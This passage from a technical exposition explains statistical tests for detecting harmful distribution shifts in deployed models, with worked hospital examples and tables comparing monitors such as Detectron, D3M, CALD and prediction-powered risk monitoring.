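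Bayesians would calculate the probability of a shift directly, from its prior probability and from how much more probable the data are under a shift than under no shift. In the hospital example, the observed flags are only about 16 times as probable under the best-fitting separate rates, 10% and 16%, as under a common rate of 11%. If 1 window in 100 has shifted, the probability of a shift after the alarm is then at most 14%, although the p-value is 0.013. A test martingale can supply the same kind of ratio. The gambler's multipliers, 1.6 for a flagged case and 0.933 for an unflagged one, are the probabilities of those outcomes at a rate of 16% divided by their probabilities at 10%, so a wealth of 20 means that the data are 20 times as probable at a rate of 16% as at 10%.

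With very large samples, the Bayesian calculation can reverse the conclusion of a test, an effect known as *Lindley's paradox*. Suppose a million cases on each side give a p-value of 0.04, which corresponds to a gap of about 0.09 percentage points in the flag rate. If the alternative is that the rate has changed by up to ten points in either direction, with all sizes equally likely, the data favour no change by about 23 to 1, because such a small gap would be unlikely under that alternative.

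The answer depends on the assumed alternative and the prior. If the analyst expects changes of at most 0.2 points, the same data favour a change by about 2 to 1. With 5% alpha and 50% power, the probability of a shift after an alarm is 9% if 1 window in 100 has shifted and 53% if 1 in 10 has, although the false-alarm rate is 5% in both cases. A new deployment has no record of how often shifts occur, so the analyst has to guess. A hospital that investigates its alarms and a random sample of its silent windows can gradually replace the guess with an estimate.

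## Can a test look for harm instead of difference?

A hospital investigating an alarm mainly needs to know whether its model now makes more mistakes. A *harmful shift* raises the model's error rate by more than a stated tolerance, and any other shift is *benign*. A tolerant test of equality checks only the distance between P and Q, so testing for harm requires a null hypothesis about the error rate.

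### Difference without harm, and harm without difference

Rabanser and colleagues found a clear difference without harm in COIL-100, a collection of photographs of 100 objects rotated through a full circle. They used angles from 0° to 175° as the source and angles from 180° to 355° as the target. Their tests detected the shift, but the classifier was as accurate on the target as on the source. When they mixed the angles at random between source and target, the tests detected no shift.

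Nguyen, Bergström and colleagues (2026), in *When to Trust a PFN*, studied the same problem on 14 datasets with two tabular foundation models, pretrained models that make predictions for a new table without further training. They called a shift benign if accuracy fell by at most 4.8 percentage points, which made seven shifts benign and seven harmful. On five of the seven benign datasets, an MMD test raised an alarm for almost every batch. On one of these five, a table for predicting adults' incomes, accuracy had risen by 9.4 points.

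Harm can also occur without a visible difference. In the earlier example of the swapped laboratory codes, accuracy fell from 90% to 10% while the distributions of the inputs and the classifier's outputs stayed the same.

The same kind of shift can be harmful or helpful depending on its direction. Podkopaev and Ramdas simulated two overlapping classes, with 25% of the source cases in class 1. The best possible classifier for that source has an error rate of 12.7%. If the share of class 1 falls to 10%, its error rate drops to 8.7%. If the share rises to about 44%, its error rate reaches 17.7%, five percentage points above the source.

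With enough data, a test of equality raises an alarm whether or not the shift is harmful. Podkopaev and Ramdas ran conformal test martingales on a benign drift, in which the share of class 1 rose slowly from 10% to 45%, and on a harmful one, in which it rose from 50% to 85%. The martingales behaved similarly in both, although their scores depended on how well the classifier predicted the true labels.

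### Testing the error rate directly

If labels arrive after the predictions, the analyst can test the error rate itself. Let R_S be the model's *risk* on the source, meaning its average loss, and R_T its risk on the target. The loss can be 1 for a mistake and 0 otherwise, or any other measure with a fixed upper and lower limit. Podkopaev and Ramdas test the null hypothesis

R_T ≤ R_S + ε,

where ε is the tolerance. The inputs, the class frequencies and the relation between them may all change without making this null false. The analyst can also replace the right-hand side with a fixed limit, such as an error rate of 20%.

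Neither risk is known exactly, so the test uses a cautious bound on each.

1. Choose the total false-alarm probability δ and split it into δ_S for the source and δ_T for the target.
2. From labelled held-out source cases, compute an upper bound U on R_S that is too low with probability at most δ_S.
3. After each labelled target case, compute a lower bound L on R_T. The bound must be *time-uniform*, meaning that the probability that it is ever too high, at any time, is at most δ_T.
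4. Raise an alarm when L exceeds U + ε.

The probability of ever raising a false alarm is at most δ_S + δ_T. If both bounds are correct when the alarm occurs, then R_T ≥ L > U + ε ≥ R_S + ε, so the null hypothesis is false. A false alarm therefore requires at least one bound to be wrong.

Suppose the hospital's classifier made 100 mistakes on 1,000 labelled reference cases. The hospital tolerates a rise of five points and sets δ_S and δ_T to 0.025 each. Hoeffding's inequality, a general bound for averages of limited quantities, gives

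U = 0.10 + √(ln(1/0.025)/(2 × 1000)) ≈ 0.143.

The lower bound on the target risk must therefore exceed 19.3%. A simple time-uniform version of Hoeffding's bound subtracts a margin of

ln(1/δ_T)/(λt) + λ/8

from the average error after t cases, where the analyst fixes λ in advance. With λ = 0.172, the margin is about 21.4/t + 0.0215.

| Labelled new cases | Margin | Observed error rate needed for an alarm |
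|---|---|---|
| 200 | 12.9 points | 32.2% |
| 600 | 5.7 points | 25.0% |
| 2,000 | 3.2 points | 22.5% |
| 10,000 | 2.4 points | 21.7% |

If the error rate rises to 25%, the hospital can expect an alarm after roughly 600 labelled cases. A rise to 18% is also harmful by the hospital's definition, but this monitor would almost never detect it. Tighter bounds reduce the problem. Hoeffding's inequality does not account for rare mistakes varying less from sample to sample than fair coin flips do. In Podkopaev and Ramdas's simulations with 1,000 reference cases, methods that adapt to the variance gave an upper bound only about 2.5 points above the observed source risk. The most powerful test in their simulations used a bound based on betting.

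### When the error rate drifts

When the target's error rate may keep changing, Podkopaev and Ramdas test the *running risk*, the average of the expected losses from the first target case to the latest. The betting bound assumes a constant error rate, so they replace it with one that allows the rate to vary. In a simulation where the share of class 1 rose by ten points every 200 cases, from 25% to 85%, this test consistently detected the harmful increase.

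Averaging over the whole past makes a late shift hard to detect. Suppose the hospital's error rate stays at 10% for 10,000 cases and then jumps to 25%. The running risk passes 15% only after another 5,000 cases, and until then the null hypothesis is true, so an alarm would count as false. The analyst can instead start a new test at every case and raise an alarm as soon as any of them rejects. This guarantees an average run length (the average number of cases between false alarms) of at least 1/δ, so guaranteeing 10,000 cases requires δ = 0.0001 for each test.

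The method also works when labels arrive late and in batches, but the alarm is then late too. The labelled cases must represent all the cases of interest. A lender, for example, learns about defaults only on the loans it granted, and its error rate on those loans may differ from its error rate on all applicants.

Podkopaev and Ramdas tried the test on a network trained on clean MNIST digits, with a tolerance of ten points and 50 runs for each type of image. The test did not show a harmful increase on clean images. Among the corrupted images, only those with digits moved sideways were consistently harmful, although a person would probably find them the easiest to read. Images with blurred digits or a zigzag line across the digits were not.

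They also monitored a CIFAR-10 image classifier that returns a set of labels designed to contain the true one at least 90% of the time. With a tolerance of five points, only the densest of three levels of artificial fog was consistently harmful. Fog did less harm to a version with larger label sets. Whether a shift is harmful therefore depends on the model and its users' needs, as well as on the data.

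### Allowing for mild changes in the inputs

In *WATCH* (2025), Prinster and colleagues use a different null hypothesis, that the new data follow the source distribution except for a change in the inputs that the monitor can correct for. They give more weight to reference cases that resemble the new data, much as Hu and Lei do, and bet against the resulting conformal p-values with a test martingale. The weights correct for a mild covariate shift, but the martingale grows if there is a concept shift or if the inputs are far from any in the source.

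An alarm from this monitor indicates a shift that the weights cannot correct. Such a shift is often harmful, but a change in p(y ∣ x) can leave the error rate the same or lower it. A mild covariate shift can also be harmful. If the model makes more mistakes on patients over 80 and their share doubles, the weights account for the change in age, but the hospital still receives more wrong predictions.

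### A few labels and many unlabelled cases

Labels are often expensive, but unlabelled cases are plentiful. *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts* (Zhang, Cai and colleagues, 2026) uses labelled and unlabelled cases together to test the same null about the running risk. A second model supplies provisional labels for every case, and the true labels of a few cases correct its mistakes.

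Suppose the hospital has 1,500 unlabelled and 100 labelled cases. According to the provisional labels, the classifier is wrong on 18% of the unlabelled cases and 20% of the labelled ones. According to the true labels, it is wrong on 22% of the labelled cases, so the provisional labels understate the error rate by about two points. Adding those two points to the 18% gives a corrected estimate of 20%.

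The correction makes the estimate unbiased even if the second model is poor, provided that labelled and unlabelled cases come from the same distribution. A good second model makes the estimate more precise. If the true and provisional labels disagree in six of the 100 labelled cases about whether the classifier erred, the standard error is 2.6 points, compared with 4.1 points for the labelled cases alone. It would take about 250 labelled cases to get the same precision without the second model. Zhang and colleagues also use past data to adjust the weight of the provisional labels, so labels from a poor second model receive little weight.

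They tested the method with one labelled and 15 unlabelled cases per time step, and allowed a total false-alarm probability of 25%. In one experiment, the noise in CIFAR-10 photographs gradually increased, and the true risk crossed the limit at step 600. The new method raised an alarm at about step 760, compared with step 800 for the test that used only labels. It saved about 40 labels but used about 11,400 unlabelled images. A monitor that used no true labels did not raise an alarm during the experiment.

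In another experiment, a language model answered questions that became harder, and its risk crossed the limit at step 280. The method raised an alarm at about step 500, compared with step 530 for labels alone. With the adjusted weights, the average alarm came at step 509 when a small model supplied the provisional labels and at step 450 when GPT-4.1 did.

Rabanser and colleagues use labels more selectively. After an alarm, a domain classifier ranks the new cases by how confidently it assigns them to the target, and a person labels the top-ranked ones. If the deployed model is inaccurate on these cases, the analyst treats the shift as harmful. In their experiments, this required labels for 0.1% to 1% of the target cases. Because the check covers only the most unusual cases, it can exaggerate the harm when these are the hardest, and it can miss mistakes on cases that look familiar.

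### Why a test without labels needs an assumption

Suppose the hospital begins to receive patients from a new district, and their records differ from those in the reference sample. In one possible case, the classifier is still wrong 10% of the time. In another, the records are exactly the same as in the first case, but many of the patients carry a new strain of a disease and need urgent care for reasons the records do not show, so the classifier is wrong 40% of the time.

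A test without new labels uses only the new records, the classifier's outputs and the labelled source data. These have the same distribution in both worlds, so the probability of an alarm is also the same in both, whatever the sample size or test statistic. If the test keeps its false-alarm rate at or below 5% in the first world, its power in the second is therefore at most 5%.

To resolve this, the analyst has to rule out one of the worlds by assumption. The most common choice is covariate shift, which assumes that p(y ∣ x) stays fixed and so excludes the new strain. The analyst can then use the labelled source cases to estimate how often the model errs on similar new cases. Even under this assumption, the error rate on records unlike any in the source remains unknown.

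Leest and colleagues tested what happens when the assumption is wrong, using a model that predicts which customers of a music streaming service will cancel. Recorded activity can fall because customers listen less, which makes them more likely to cancel, or because a fault in the data pipeline replaces some activity counts with zeros, which does not. The researchers estimated the model's F1 score, a measure of classification quality between 0 and 1, in two ways that need no new labels. Reweighting the labelled reference cases assumes that customers have changed. Optimal transport, which gives each new case the label of the reference case it is paired with, assumes that only the recording has changed.

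| What happened | Average error from reweighting | Average error from optimal transport |
|---|---|---|
| Customers listened less | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| The pipeline failed | 0.16 | 0.05 |
| Both | 0.11 | 0.36 |

Each method was accurate only when its assumption was true. After the pipeline failure, reweighting had a larger error than the 0.09 that came from assuming the F1 score had not changed.

Solozobov (2026), in *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems*, illustrated the problem with 1.37 million loans from the online lender Lending Club. Four monitors tracked the inputs and the model's scores. When Solozobov changed only the relation between inputs and labels, all four readings stayed exactly the same in every time window, as they had to, because the monitors do not use labels.

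### Outlier scores and disagreement

One way to test for harm is to assume that a model does worse on unusual inputs. Vathy Kamulete's *Test for Non-Negligible Adverse Shifts* (2021) gives each case an outlier score and takes as its null hypothesis that the new sample is not substantially worse than the old one on these scores, so a shift towards more typical cases doesn't raise an alarm. The test detects harm only if outlier scores rise with the model's errors, and they would not for an unusual input that is easy to classify. Podkopaev and Ramdas also point out that the test is meant to be run once, not for continuous monitoring.

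Ginsberg, Liang and Krishnan (2022), in *A Learning Based Hypothesis Test for Harmful Covariate Shift*, propose a test called Detectron that measures how easily other classifiers can disagree with the deployed model on new cases. If several classifiers fit the source data equally well but give different answers on the new cases, the source data are not enough to determine the right answers.

1. Train a new classifier to predict the correct labels on the training data and to disagree with the deployed model on the new cases. Each of the m new cases gets a weight of 1/(m + 1), so disagreeing on all of them counts for less than one correct training case.
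2. Set aside the new cases on which the two disagree, and train another classifier on the remaining ones. Continue for up to five classifiers. The test statistic is the share of new cases on which at least one classifier disagrees.
3. Repeat the procedure on 100 batches of held-out source cases of the same size. Raise an alarm if the share for the new batch is above the 95th percentile of these.

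The stated null hypothesis is that the new inputs lie within the range where the model generalises well. But the threshold comes from source batches, so the test guarantees a 5% false-alarm rate only when source and target have the same distribution. If the shift is benign, the rate may be higher.

The table gives the power of a variant that compares the entropy of the classifiers' average prediction. This entropy is high when the classifiers disagree. CIFAR-10.1 contains newly collected photographs, Camelyon17 contains tissue slides from different hospitals, and the heart disease data come from several countries.

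| Shift | New cases | Detectron | KS tests on softmax outputs | Domain classifier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10.1 | 10 | 35% | 7% | 3% |
| CIFAR-10.1 | 50 | 92% | 12% | 4% |
| Camelyon17 | 10 | 97% | 16% | 11% |
| Camelyon17 | 50 | 100% | 87% | 59% |
| Heart disease | 10 | 45% | 13% | 15% |
| Heart disease | 50 | 100% | 46% | 98% |

These are large gains for such small samples. But all three shifts lower the deployed model's accuracy, so the experiment measures power against harmful shifts, not how often the test raises an alarm for benign ones. Ginsberg and colleagues also warn that the test may fail when the type of model is too simple for the task, because classifiers of that type may be unable to disagree with the deployed model where it is wrong.

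Nguyen, Shui and colleagues address benign shifts in *Reliably Detecting Model Failures in Deployment Without Labels* (2025). Their monitor, D3M, also measures disagreement, but it uses a Bayesian model and needs no training data after deployment. Its null hypothesis is that the shift does not make the model worse. They prove that, under certain assumptions, D3M rarely raises an alarm for such shifts and reliably detects harmful ones. The proof needs assumptions because of the impossibility argument. On image and healthcare data, D3M's power varied more between runs than that of other methods, so it needs careful tuning before use.

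### Estimating the errors

*Sequential Harmful Shift Detection Without Labels* (Amoukou, Bewley and colleagues, 2024) adapts Podkopaev and Ramdas's test by training a second model to predict the first model's errors. Because such predictions are often poor, the method uses them only to separate high-error cases from low-error ones. It uses labelled source data to choose cut-offs for the true and predicted errors, so that at most 20% of the cases the second model flags are false alarms. The null hypothesis is that the share of high-error cases, averaged over time, has risen by no more than the tolerance.

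Suppose 10% of the hospital's source cases have high errors. The error model also flags 10% of source cases, 8% correctly and 2% wrongly. In the new data, it flags 25% of cases. If wrong flags still make up at most 2% of all cases, at least 23% of the new cases have high errors. The monitor subtracts margins for sampling error and raises an alarm if the result exceeds the source share of high-error cases plus the tolerance.

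The link to harm depends on the assumption that wrong flags do not become more common. If the new patients merely look difficult, the true share of high errors might be 10% when the calculation gives 23%. The assumption concerns the share of all cases that are wrongly flagged, so it can fail even when the error model is as precise as before. If 25% of cases are flagged and 20% of those flags are wrong, wrong flags make up 5% of all cases instead of 2%. Amoukou and colleagues found only small violations of the assumption in realistic settings.

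Their experiments use a more powerful version, which compares the 23% with the 8% of source cases that had high error and that the error model flagged, instead of with all 10% that had high error. This changes the null hypothesis, so an alarm supports the claim that correctly flagged high-error cases have become more common, but the total share of high errors may not have changed.

They created 7,273 shifts in four tabular datasets by leaving some types of case out of the training data and gradually adding them back. The number of harmful shifts depended heavily on the definition of harm. With the true errors available, a test on the average error found 1,218 harmful shifts, and a test on the share of high errors found 2,971. Without labels, the test on the share of high errors detected on average 83% of the shifts it had found harmful using the true errors, and 11% of its alarms were false.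 The test on the average error detected 67% of the shifts it had found harmful, and 41% of its alarms were false. The error models explained only about 10% to 26% of the variation in the errors.

On US census data, the shifts were real differences between states and years. A classifier trained on one state in 2014 predicted whether people elsewhere earned more than $50,000, which gave 250 target datasets for each training state. The test on the share of high errors detected 48% of the harmful shifts, and about 2% of its alarms were false. The test on the average error detected 1% of the harmful shifts.

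### How closely the alarms follow harm

Because their benchmark contains benign and harmful shifts, Nguyen and colleagues could measure both false alarms and missed harmful shifts. Their own monitor, CALD, is another disagreement test. It briefly retrains the last part of the model to change its predictions on the new batch while keeping its predictions correct on a small labelled source sample. If the model can do both, the new cases probably lie in a different region from the source cases, and CALD raises an alarm. The table shows alarm rates averaged separately over the seven benign and seven harmful datasets.

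| Monitor | Harmful shifts | Benign shifts |
|---|---|---|
| MMD | 94% | 83% |
| Test on softmax outputs | 88% | 53% |
| CALD with the TabICL model | 95% | 43% |
| CALD with the TabPFN model | 77% | 53% |

CALD with TabICL gave the best balance of these four, but it still raised an alarm for more than four in ten benign batches. These figures may also overstate its performance, because the researchers chose its learning rate for each dataset partly with shifted data that a real user would not have. They report similar average detection with a fixed learning rate. As with Detectron, the false-alarm guarantee covers only batches from the source distribution. With K calibration batches, it allows a false-alarm rate of up to α + 1/(K + 1), which is about 7% for the 50 batches they used.

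Nguyen and colleagues explain why a monitor of this type cannot track harm exactly. If p(y ∣ x) stays the same, a shift changes accuracy only by changing the share of cases that fall where the model makes mistakes. Suppose 40% of the hospital's patients are under 40, 50% are between 40 and 80, and 10% are over 80, and the model makes mistakes only on those over 80. If the shares change to 10%, 80% and 10%, the age distribution is very different but the error rate is the same. A monitor that compares ages, or features related to age, still raises an alarm.

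They saw the same effect in artificial two-class data. Moving the inputs parallel to the boundary between the classes does not affect accuracy. CALD performed near chance level when the inputs moved by 0.7 standard deviations, as it should for a harmless shift, but it raised alarms when they moved by 2.1 or 7.1.
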